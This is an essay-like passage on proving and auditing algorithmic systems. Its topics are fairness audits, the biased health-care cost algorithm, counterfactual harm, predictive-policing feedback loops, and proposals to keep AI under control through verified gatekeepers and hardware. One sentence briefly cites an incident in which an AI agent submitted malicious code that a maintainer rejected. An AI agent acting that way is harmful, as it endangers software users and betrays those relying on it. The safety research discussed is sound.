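Kearns and colleagues recommend using ordinary machine learning methods to audit software. In their experiments, a fast regression predicts the software's decisions from the protected attributes to identify a subgroup that the software may treat unusually. The auditor then checks the actual decision rate for that subgroup. They also use auditing to train fairer software. An auditing program finds the worst-treated subgroup, a learning program adjusts the decision rule to treat it better, and the process repeats. On a public dataset about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes,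 this produced rules that had roughly equal false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups and kept useful accuracy.

An auditor who finds a badly treated subgroup with a regression can confirm it by counting, but a regression can also miss such a subgroup. A plain linear regression on race and sex would find nothing in the example of black men and white women, because neither attribute predicts the decision on its own. The auditor would have to suspect beforehand that combinations matter and add a separate term for this one.

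Searching too widely causes false alarms. Among billions of subgroups, some with only a few members will have unusual approval rates by chance. If every possible subgroup counted, every imperfect system would fail, because the people it judged wrongly are also a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the search to a family of simple rules and test on enough data to rule out coincidence.

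These problems also occur outside invented examples. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports later experiments in which common methods for making software fair often equalised rates for each attribute separately but left large gaps for combinations of attributes. Auditors of public systems have paid little attention to such gaps. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 audits, of which 21 were mainly about discrimination, and said that discrimination against people with particular combinations of attributes needed more research.

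## Stating a harm precisely enough to prove its absence

A verifier can check the swap and ratio properties because somebody has already written them as formulas. Most worries about algorithmic systems start out much vaguer, and someone has to make them precise before a proof can begin.

### From a concern to a formula

Suppose a hospital can give extra nursing support to three in every hundred patients, and wants it to go to those who would gain most, whatever their race. Turning this goal into something a verifier can check takes four decisions, and each can leave out part of that goal.

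1. Decide which fact about the patients matters. Nobody can observe in advance how much a patient would gain, so the hospital looks for the sickest patients instead. It may then pass over someone moderately ill whom a nurse could have helped a great deal.
2. Choose a way to measure that fact. The hospital could count diagnoses, use blood tests or add up the cost of treatment. A count of diagnoses misses illnesses that no doctor has noticed, and costs miss treatment that a patient needed but never got.
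3. Choose what to compare. The hospital might require that equally sick patients have the same chance of support, or that patients with the same score be equally sick. The two sound alike, but a system can meet one and fail the other.
4. Write the formula, including which patients it covers, over what period, and how large a difference counts. If the formula compares averages, large differences between individuals can cancel out.

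In the benefits example, the loss came at the last step, because a rule that total income never falls still let some people earn more without any increase in their total income. Whether that is acceptable is a political choice, and the legislature has to make it before anyone starts a proof.

### A health-care algorithm that met its specification

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that many American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the patient's medical costs for the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

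A proof that the program met its specification would have correctly shown that race could not affect the score directly, because the program never received it, and that every patient above the cut-off went forward. With an accurate model of future patients, a verifier might also have proved that patients with the same score would cost about the same, whatever their race. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients did go on to cost about as much as White patients, with averages of $35,541 and $34,059 respectively.

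Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work commitments, distrust of doctors and doctors' own bias. Even a perfect prediction of costs would therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick White one, so proving that the program predicted costs more accurately would not have ruled out this harm.

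In their audit, Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by using information that the specification left out. They linked the scores of nearly 50,000 patients to medical records. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. These counts depend on doctors having diagnosed the illnesses, but measurements also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

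To estimate the size of the effect, they simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally healthy. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used each patient's actual health, which a real program would have to predict. Three new programs they trained on the hospital's data are probably a better guide to what a developer could achieve.

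| What the program predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each row is a defensible reading of "need", and verification would give no reason to choose one over another. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own data from 3.7 million patients. In a version it worked on with the researchers, which predicted a mixture of health and cost, the excess of chronic illnesses among Black patients at the same score was 84% smaller.

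### Reasonable requirements that conflict

Even when everyone agrees on what to measure, two reasonable requirements can contradict each other. Suppose a lender's software refuses applicants whom it expects to default. Four quantities describe how it treats a group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of applicants who would default if they got a loan.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.
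- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of future defaulters whom the software approves.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who would have repaid whom the software refuses.

Alexandra Chouldechova pointed out in 2017 that these are linked:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This follows from the definitions. In a group of N people, Np would default, and the software refuses Np(1 − FNR) of them. For each of these correct refusals there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Dividing the number of mistaken refusals by the N(1 − p) people who would have repaid gives the formula.

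Now let PPV be 0.8 and FNR 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 applicants whose base rates differ. (The rates here are far higher than most banks would see.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 250 |
| Would default, and the software refuses them | 400 | 200 |
| Would repay, but the software refuses them | 100 | 50 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 50/750 = 6.7% |

The software's refusals are correct equally often in both groups, and it refuses the same share of defaulters in each. Yet people in group A who would have repaid are three times as likely to be refused as those in group B. The lender could equalise these false-positive rates by refusing another 100 creditworthy people in group B, but then only 57% of its refusals there would be correct.

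When base rates differ between groups, no lender can make all three rates equal unless it never refuses anyone who would have repaid or never catches a defaulter. This follows from arithmetic, so it applies to human loan officers too. Writing the requirements as formulas at least exposes the conflict before anyone builds the software, because a constraint solver given all of them would report that they are unsatisfiable.

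Choosing which requirement to drop takes a judgement about fairness. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints a 2020 comment by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus that compares four definitions of fairness. One of them, equality of opportunity, here amounts to equal false-positive rates. Kusner and Loftus object that the ability to repay can depend on unfair treatment, for example if employers are less willing to hire people with disabilities. So group A's higher base rate may partly result from an earlier harm. The lender would also struggle to measure any of these rates except from loans it had made, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

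### Defining harm itself

Kusner and Loftus recommend causal models, which describe how changing one thing would change others. Two groups of researchers have used these models to define harm in general.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. If U measures how well off the person is, the expected harm is the average of

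max(0, U(default action) − U(action taken))

Taking the maximum with zero prevents one person's gain from cancelling another's loss.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive again. The utility U is 1 for a patient who lives and 0 for one who dies. Treatment 1 causes no harm, because it kills nobody who would have lived without it. If treatment 2 kills patients regardless of how they would have fared untreated, half of the 20% would have lived without it, and its expected harm is 0.1. Its expected benefit is also higher, at 0.4 against 0.3, so both treatments have a net gain of 0.3, but most doctors would still choose treatment 1.

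No trial can measure this harm directly, because nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. A trial of either treatment would show that 20% of treated patients die and 50% of untreated patients live. These figures fit any harm from 0 (if everyone who dies under treatment would have died anyway) to 0.2 (if all of them would have lived). Testing more patients doesn't narrow this range. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with the same problem in tools that advise experts, where harm means that an expert who is wrong with the tool would have been right without it. With further assumptions, ordinary data can put limits on the average harm.

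*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm relative to a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An event harms someone if it leaves that person below the default level and if the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. The harm is "strict" if the alternative would not have led to anything worse.

Beckers and colleagues apply this to a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path. Its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, but the collision is eight seconds away. The car steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, who would have suffered worse injuries in the collision. If no injury scores 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and the collision 0, and the default is 1, Bob's outcome is below the default. To test what caused his injury, they hold fixed the fact that he did not hit the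 other car. He would then have been unhurt if the car had not steered into the fence, so steering into it harmed him. But without that fact held fixed, doing nothing would have led to the collision and a score of 0, so the harm was not strict.

Bob disagrees. He says he could have swerved round the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the model includes this third option and accepts his view of his own driving, the harm is strict. The definition doesn't settle who is right, and Beckers and colleagues say they did not mean it to. It shows exactly what the manufacturer and Bob disagree about, which could help a court but leaves a verifier with two specifications.

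Holding facts fixed also helps with harms that would have happened anyway. If a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy, the refugees are no worse off than they would have been without the bombing, yet the drone surely harmed them. Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a more elaborate definition that follows particular causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller pick the paths that give the desired answer. They also object to default actions, because if the default is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them and triggers a rare, severe allergy has by definition done no harm.

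Richens and colleagues reply that the definition by Beckers and colleagues sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful, and that it is too hard to compute except in simple models. It could not be applied to their own model of an antipsychotic drug, in which a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and gave up only 2% of the benefit. Beckers and colleagues accept that the computation is hard in the worst case, but expect real disputes about harm to involve few variables. The disagreement is unresolved, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sets out both kinds of account.

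The choice of default matters more for the bank. Under the first definition, if the default action is to lend to nobody, no refusal can be harmful. If the default is the bank's old lending policy, refusing someone that policy would have approved is harmful whenever the loan would have helped. Beckers and colleagues give a similar example, in which withholding a tip harms an American waiter, who relies on tips, but not a European one who doesn't expect any. They consider this flexibility a strength, and it does make the assumption visible, but someone still has to decide what an applicant is entitled to expect. Both definitions also need a model of what would otherwise have happened, so a proof based on either can only be as good as its environment model.

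### Measures that stand in for harms

Several governments have proposed or introduced impact assessments for algorithmic systems, which estimate what a system changes compared with a world without it. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argued that "impacts" are measures people construct so that institutions can act on them, and that these measures may miss the harms they stand for. An environmental assessment, for example, estimates how much pollution will enter a river, but not the illnesses that follow or the loss of a place to swim.

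One of their examples closely resembles the health-care program. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use software to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It predicts whether someone will report the child again and whether the authorities will place the child in foster care. The writer Virginia Eubanks objected that neither outcome is abuse. Both record how other people responded to a family, so the software can learn and repeat those people's biases.

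Another example is a 2018 assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar, which a consultancy carried out in partnership with the company. It listed effects on rights such as security and privacy. According to Metcalf and colleagues, it did not mention the crisis in which some 650,000 Rohingya refugees fled to Bangladesh. The omission may reflect the assessment's scope more than any difficulty of measurement, since refugees are fairly easy to count.

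Metcalf and colleagues also describe an "assessor's regress". An assessment is adequate if it detects the possible harms, but finding out which harms are possible requires an assessment. Verification has the same problem, because a verifier can prove every property on a list without showing that the list is complete. Metcalf and colleagues think the regress ends only when regulators, companies, outside investigators and the people affected agree on what to measure, and an institution has the power to demand changes.

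Experts can agree on a measure that hides a harm. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used health algorithms by how well they predicted cost, so the measure that hid the harm was the industry standard. This is a reason to include patients, who might have mentioned care that they needed and couldn't get. Measures can still be useful, and the audit that exposed the problem also relied on constructed ones, but they were closer to what mattered.

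### Whether testing avoids the problem

A tester can run a system without first listing everything that might be wrong with it, but needs an oracle, a way of judging whether an output is correct, to call any output a failure. An automatic oracle is itself a form of specification. A tester who checked the health-care program's scores against the next year's costs would have passed it, however many patients the test included.

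Human judgement can catch harms that nobody has specified. Suppose a widow closes the account she shared with her husband and opens one in her own name, and the bank's software refuses her a loan because the account is new. Probably nobody at the bank would have thought to write a rule against penalising bereavement, but a loan officer who read her file could see the problem at once. In the AISI incident, the open-source maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code without needing a specification.

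This advantage holds when the harm is visible in a single case and someone who understands the situation reads that case. But reading is slow. By the 3/n rule, an officer who finds nothing wrong in 300 randomly chosen decisions can conclude only that recognisable harms affect at most one applicant in a hundred. Automatic tests can look for much rarer failures, but only of kinds that somebody has already described.

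People are much worse at seeing a harm that consists of a pattern across many cases. Doctors using the health-care program received background information about each patient above the 55th percentile before deciding whom to enrol. Of the patients enrolled in the care programme, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which their statistical test could not distinguish from the actual figure. Picking those with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so this is not a pure test of the doctors' judgement. But a single patient's file could not have shown them that Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

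An audit can reveal such patterns, but usually only the ones the auditors look for. The health-care audit compared Black and White patients, and could have missed an equally large gap between patients with and without a car. Metcalf and colleagues note that outside audits can reveal harms that a system's designers did not anticipate. One of their examples is Gender Shades, in which Joy Buolamwini and her collaborators found that commercial facial recognition was least accurate for darker-skinned women. The auditors were looking for differences by skin colour and gender, though the companies may not have been.

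Audits concentrate on a few kinds of harm. Of the 62 that Bandy reviewed, 50 were mainly about discrimination or distortion, such as a search engine favouring certain news outlets. This is partly because Bandy searched for phrases like "algorithmic discrimination" and "algorithmic fairness". Bandy also required well-defined outcome measures and left out nine studies of how people experience or perceive a system. Leaving them out is reasonable in a review of audits, but people's own accounts are likely to include harms that nobody had thought to measure.

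### Questions asked after a harm

Proof can also start from a harm that a person has noticed. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, accept that writing a specification for a decision program often raises legal and political questions with no agreed answer. They built a tool, soid, for investigating a program after something has gone wrong. The investigator turns the program's log of the incident into equations, then changes some of the values or lets them vary over a range. A solver determines whether the program might have acted differently under those changes, or always would have.

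In one simulated example, a self-driving car enters a junction without the right of way because another car is signalling a turn. The other car drives straight on and they crash. The investigator asks whether a different signal could have made the self-driving car wait, and whether it would have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling. A car that drives with ordinary care could have waited in the first case but would not have waited in the second. A reckless car would not have waited in either. A car designed to cause crashes would have waited only in the second case, to lure the other driver into its path.

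Each question is a small specification, which the investigator can write because the crash has shown what matters. The answers cover every case in the chosen range, whereas rerunning the simulation would cover only some. However, Judson and colleagues' method requires the program itself, accurate logs and an incident to investigate. A patient whom the health-care program passed over would not have known what score an equally sick White patient had received, and so would have had little reason to ask for an investigation.

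## Guarantees about a system together with its surroundings

An overdose happens in a patient's blood and a wrongful arrest happens on a street, but software only produces numbers. To prove that a program never leads to such a harm, a verifier needs an environment model as well as a specification. An environment model is a mathematical description of the surroundings in which a system acts. The result has the form

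(S and M) ⇒ not H

where S describes the software, M describes its surroundings and H is the harm. The proof establishes only the arrow, which means "implies". If M is false, H can still occur although the proof contains no mistake. If M contradicts itself, a verifier can prove anything from it, including that a dangerous system is safe. The theorem about the vancomycin network, for instance, is about a body that behaves as a single well-mixed volume.

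### Patrols that create their own data

Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. Some records come from residents who call the police. Others come from officers on patrol, who can only discover crimes in the places they visit. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the officers' discoveries with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each of two districts:

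1. At the start, the number of balls of each colour matches the crimes on record in that district.
2. Each day the software draws a ball at random, sends the only officer to the district of that colour, and puts the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

If crime is equally common in both districts, the long-run split of patrols depends on early luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the rates differ even slightly, early luck no longer affects the split, but the result is worse. With a 10% chance of discovering a crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B, the software ends up sending practically every patrol to B.

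To see why, let x be A's share of the balls. An average day adds 0.10x balls for A and 0.11(1 − x) for B. Whenever x is between 0 and 1, A's share of the new balls is smaller than x, so x keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues wanted patrols to be proportional to crime, which would give A about 48% of them.

Including crimes that residents report weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it. Ensign and colleagues used estimates of drug use in two districts of Oakland, California. By those estimates, the district with more drug use should receive 56.7% of patrols. When the simulation counted only crimes that officers discovered, that district ended up with all the patrols. When residents' reports have equal weight, the formula gives it about 60%, even if we generously assume that residents report crime at its true rate.

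Suppose a verifier proves that the software always draws fairly and adds one ball for each recorded crime. The runaway would still happen, because the software's decisions affect which crimes the police record. A proof about the software alone does not cover this effect, because it takes the records as given.

Ensign and colleagues added a model of how patrols produce records, which let them prove that the harm occurs and find a repair. In the repaired version, when the officer discovers a crime, the software draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two draws differ in colour. A district that gets 90% of the patrols therefore has 90% of its discoveries left out. An average day now adds 0.10x(1 − x) balls for A and 0.11x(1 − x) for B, which is the correct ratio of 10 to 11. When Ensign and colleagues simulated a similar repair on PredPol, a commercial program, its forecasts fluctuated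 widely around the correct ratio.

The repair depends on M's assumption that officers discover crimes in proportion to how many there are. If the areas have equal crime but officers record twice as much in A, perhaps because they stop more people there, the repaired software sends two-thirds of the patrols to A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that there is considerable evidence that crime records are skewed by area and type of crime, and that their solution might not work if so.

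### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around proofs of this form. A world model, the paper's term for an environment model, predicts the effects of the AI's outputs. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be a proof or a limit on the probability of harm.

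They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives examples from each scale.

| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited (3) | Models with a proof that they follow from the laws of physics (4) |
| Specification (0 to 7) | Human judges' impressions (1) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3) | Everything people might want, in every context (7) |
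| Verifier (0 to 10) | Ad hoc tests (1) | Fuzzing (4 and 5) | A sound limit on the probability of failure (9) |

The verifier scale ranks testing and proof together, and Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. Level 8 is a search for which one can calculate how much has been left uncovered. But a high grade on one part doesn't make up for a low grade on another. For example, a perfect proof about a learned simulator guarantees something only about the simulator.

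Level 5, the highest level for world models, uses no world model because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The swap property from the lending example is such a specification. It concerns only the software's inputs and outputs, so verifying it doesn't require a model of the applicants.

People are harder to leave out of most other properties, and their behaviour is harder to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should allow a whole range of human behaviour, and that the verifier should prove safety for all of it. A wider range makes the model more believable but weakens the guarantee. Suppose the two districts have equal crime, and officers in each might record anything from half the true rate to double it. The repaired patrol software then sends between 20% and 80% of patrols to A. This guarantee rules out the runaway, but it would still allow a gross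 imbalance.

They also show how to allow for the model being wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a day and ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is 69% over a year. Finding ε is difficult and usually takes observation. By the 3/n rule, showing that a model is wrong on fewer than one day in a thousand requires about 3,000 days of correct predictions, or more than eight years.

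### Machines that demand a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Their reason is that even the cleverest system can't prove a falsehood or do something provably impossible. People could let an untrusted AI write both a program and its proof, as long as they kept control of the specification and the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of code.

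Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce the rule. Without a proof, processors would not run code, DNA synthesis machines would not operate and drones would not take off. A terrorist group trying to release an engineered virus would face such a check at every stage, from designing the virus with AI to spreading it with drones.

Their claim that no other path exists relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of some axioms can be proved from them. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may well find. This is right for a finite computer cut off from the world, though the proof might be too long for anyone to find. When the axioms describe the world, a proof may be missing only because they leave something out. If the axioms describing a hospital don't specify whether nurses double-check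 doses, no safety property that depends on double-checking can be proved, even if the nurses always do it.

Access control suits the proposal best. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. The environment model can be short, since its main assumptions are that the hardware works as described and that attackers can't break the cryptography. But the property leaves out a lot, including whether credentials are easy to guess. They report that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof of access control would still have held, because anyone who typed eight zeros had valid credentials.

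### The British programme changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to finish at the end of 2027. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann explains that the programme originally aimed to show AI working in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", which check what the AI proposes against a specification.

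In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the programme was dropping its plan to train specialised AI and moving the £18 million to modelling and proof tools that any AI could use. Dalrymple attributed the change to how fast AI was advancing. Ammann, who was also an author of the 2024 paper and has since taken over as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

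ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has moved further away from physical systems, according to its web page. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on software that controls physical processes, though projects from the first round continue, including one on the supply of medicines. It is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, on topics ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

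Some evidence suggests that the narrower target is realistic. Ammann cites an American military programme in which verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by red teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter. That is a good result for software security, but it doesn't show that anyone can prove a helicopter won't crash.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

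Critics of these proposals accept that verifiers can prove things about programs, but doubt that anyone can describe the physical world accurately enough for a proof about it to mean much. For example, proving that a DNA synthesis machine makes only what is safe for people would require predicting how its products affect the human body. In 2022, one of the most detailed simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium that researchers had reduced to nearly the minimum number of genes it needed to survive. A human body has some 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and a virus may take years to do its damage.

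Defenders reply that physicists already know laws that cover everything in ordinary life, and that engineers have reliable approximations for their own fields. But nobody can calculate from the laws of particle physics what a new virus will do in a lung. Their better reply, which also answers the objection based on Rice's theorem, is that engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify. They can do this for a lock or a processor, but not for the human body, which they didn't design.

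Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a defender's model has to cover every plan an attacker might try. They are right that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. Ensign and colleagues' assumption about crime records is a good example, since any reader can see and dispute it.

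*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought that a safety proof might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". This worry seems weaker, because new physics is unlikely to change how a processor checks a password, and because Dalrymple and colleagues would require the system to stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate.

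Even a perfect model can't predict what will happen without data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply. Critics think such facts are far too numerous to measure. In 2024 researchers published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain that took up 1.4 petabytes, and a whole brain is about a million times larger. The problem nearly disappears for access control, because the starting conditions are mostly a list of accounts and keys that the computer already holds.

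How hard it is to verify a DNA synthesis machine depends on what has to be proved. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If that means refusing sequences on a list, a verifier only has to prove that the machine compares strings of letters correctly, though such a machine could still make a dangerous virus that isn't on the list. They also propose an AI that verifies whether the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a set limit, which requires knowledge of biology that nobody has. Showing that one of these guarantees is feasible or infeasible therefore doesn't settle whether the other is feasible.

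The critics' last objection, which affects both kinds, is that a proof doesn't show that a physical machine matches its description. Anybody can check a proof about prime numbers, but someone who buys a verified machine also needs to know that it is the one described in the proof, with no manufacturing fault or hidden component. A person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues expect proof certificates to work between parties that barely trust each other, and compare them with the verification of nuclear treaties. That comparison partly supports the critics, since inspectors have had to visit the sites. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when someone tampers with it. This helps after delivery, but the buyer still has to trust the factory. Ammann lists the problem among the programme's open challenges.

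### "Formal Verification is Overrated"

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a property-based testing library for Python with about a million users. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that he likes formal verification and wants it as one method among several, but that many papers overstate what it can do.

He argued that nobody can usefully reason about the weights of a modern AI model, because even a small one has a few billion, and because a proof that treats them as exact real numbers is irrelevant when computers round. He is right about the size, judging by the networks in the verification competitions, but he overstates the problem of rounding, which some verifiers allow for. Neither proposal depends on understanding the weights. Dalrymple and colleagues would have a verifier check the AI's outputs. Tegmark and Omohundro expect deployed systems to be ordinary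 verified code, such as a login system, which can be verified without analysing the weights of an AI that is trying to break in.

He next argued that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to convince him that the model matches reality. He would rather spend that time on threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong and why. He thought that proving synthetic DNA safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

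This argument is strong for harm to people, where nearly all the difficulty is in the model, but weaker for access control, where the model is short. Moving a problem can also make it easier to solve. The patrol model reduced a vague worry about biased policing to whether officers discover crime at its true rate, which researchers can investigate. Threat modelling also relies on beliefs about the world, usually without a mechanical check that its conclusions follow from them.

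Hatfield-Dodds also considered having AI write verified software instead of building generally capable AI. He broadly approves of such software but doubts that it can replace other work on safety. He expects hand-built or generated programs to perform worse than machine learning at the things machine learning does best. A tool also easily becomes an agent, because a user can ask it which action would be best, feed the answer to a robot and repeat this in a loop.

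Tegmark and Omohundro argued that neural networks are powerful because of how they learn, so ordinary code extracted from a trained network should work just as well. They gave no example of anyone doing this with a large network. The loop is a good reason to doubt that restricting AI to tools would keep people safe in general, but it doesn't weaken the case for a verified lock, which keeps out both agents and people.

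### Accidents in which every part works

NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because the jolt of its legs unfolding triggered its touchdown sensors, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres up. Tests of the legs had shown that such false signals occur, but the software requirements didn't mention them. Each part behaved as its designers expected, so a separate proof about each part could have succeeded.

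Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, uses this case to argue that many accidents come from interactions between parts rather than from the failure of any one part. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has applied the same view to AI, looking for safety in the whole arrangement of technology, people and institutions rather than in the model. The policing loop fits this view well, because patrols can concentrate in one district even when the software draws fairly and the officers record honestly.

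Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst asks who is supposed to keep the system within safe limits, what information they receive and how they could be misled. In the policing example, a commander who sees only recorded crime would find the forecasts confirmed every day, because officers find crime where the software sends them. The analysis produces a list of dangerous situations rather than a theorem, and the list may be incomplete.

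The two approaches are compatible. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications for whole systems, such as "the car avoids collisions", partly because nobody can specify what it means for a camera to recognise every object correctly. A proof about the whole lander could have exposed the fault, but only if the environment model had included the jolt of the legs. Leveson's questions are a way to find out what such a model should include.

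### Simulations and pilots

A tester can run the patrol software in a simulated city without proving anything about it. But the simulator also contains an environment model, because its code has to specify how crimes get recorded. If it generates records at fixed rates regardless of where officers are, the loop won't appear in any number of runs. Replaying last year's records has a similar flaw, because they already reflect where the police went, so software that repeats the old pattern will look accurate.

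Simulation has an advantage over proof because it can use models far too complicated for a verifier. The tester can also vary the assumptions, for example by making the simulated officers record more crime in one district, and see how much the result changes.

A pilot uses real officers, so it doesn't require a model of them, but relying on its results still means assuming that what happens during the pilot will continue afterwards. In the Oakland simulation that counted only officers' discoveries, the busier district starts with 609 of the 988 balls (62%), and each ball has a 1% chance of disappearing each day, so that old records fade. A rough calculation from these figures puts the district's average share of the balls at 64% after 90 days and over 90% after 1,000. Over 90 days, the share of days the officer spends there typically varies by about five percentage points from chance alone,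 so a three-month pilot would probably miss the drift.

A system can also change its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them, so a million safe miles could become a poor guide to the next million. A proof that the cars avoid collisions would have to include an assumption about how other people drive. A pilot trial relies on a similar assumption, but nobody has to write it down, so people may not notice when it stops being true.

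## Methods that combine search with proof

An examiner can use both a pilot, which samples the real world, and a proof about a model of it. Several methods use sampling or search for the part that nobody can prove, then apply a theorem to determine what the results guarantee.

### A vote with a proved radius

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee about a neural network of any size, because it never looks at the weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) described the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Suppose the bank has scaled every attribute so that its typical spread among applicants is 1. To decide on an application x, the bank does the following:

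1. Make many copies of x and add random noise to every attribute of each copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on every copy and count the approvals and refusals.
3. Give the applicant whichever answer wins the vote.
4. Calculate a lower limit p on the share of votes that this answer would win with endless copies. The limit has a small chance α of being wrong.
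5. If p is above one half, calculate the radius

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. By the theorem, the same answer would win the vote for every application whose distance from x is less than R. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the attributes.

To see why, suppose the application moves a distance d in some direction. Among all networks that give the winning answer a share p of the votes at x, that share falls fastest for the one that splits the inputs with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. After the move, the share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. The share for the bank's network can't be lower than this, so it also stays above one half.

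Suppose σ is 0.5 and 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies vote for approval. With α at one in a thousand, p is about 0.89 and Φ⁻¹(p) about 1.23, so R is about 0.61. If incomes have a spread of £20,000, the applicant's income alone could change by £12,000 without affecting the decision. The certificate also covers a change of 0.4 in each of two attributes (a distance of 0.57), but not in each of three (0.69). If p were at least 0.98, the radius would exceed 1, and the certificate would also cover a change in the applicant's sex alone, provided the bank codes sex as 0 or 1.

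The votes are sampled, but the bank draws the noise itself, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which applications arrive. Unlike the 3/n bound, it holds even against an attacker who picks the worst application within the radius. The votes may still be misleading, with probability at most α. If α is one in a thousand, a bank that certified 60,000 decisions could expect up to 60 wrong certificates.

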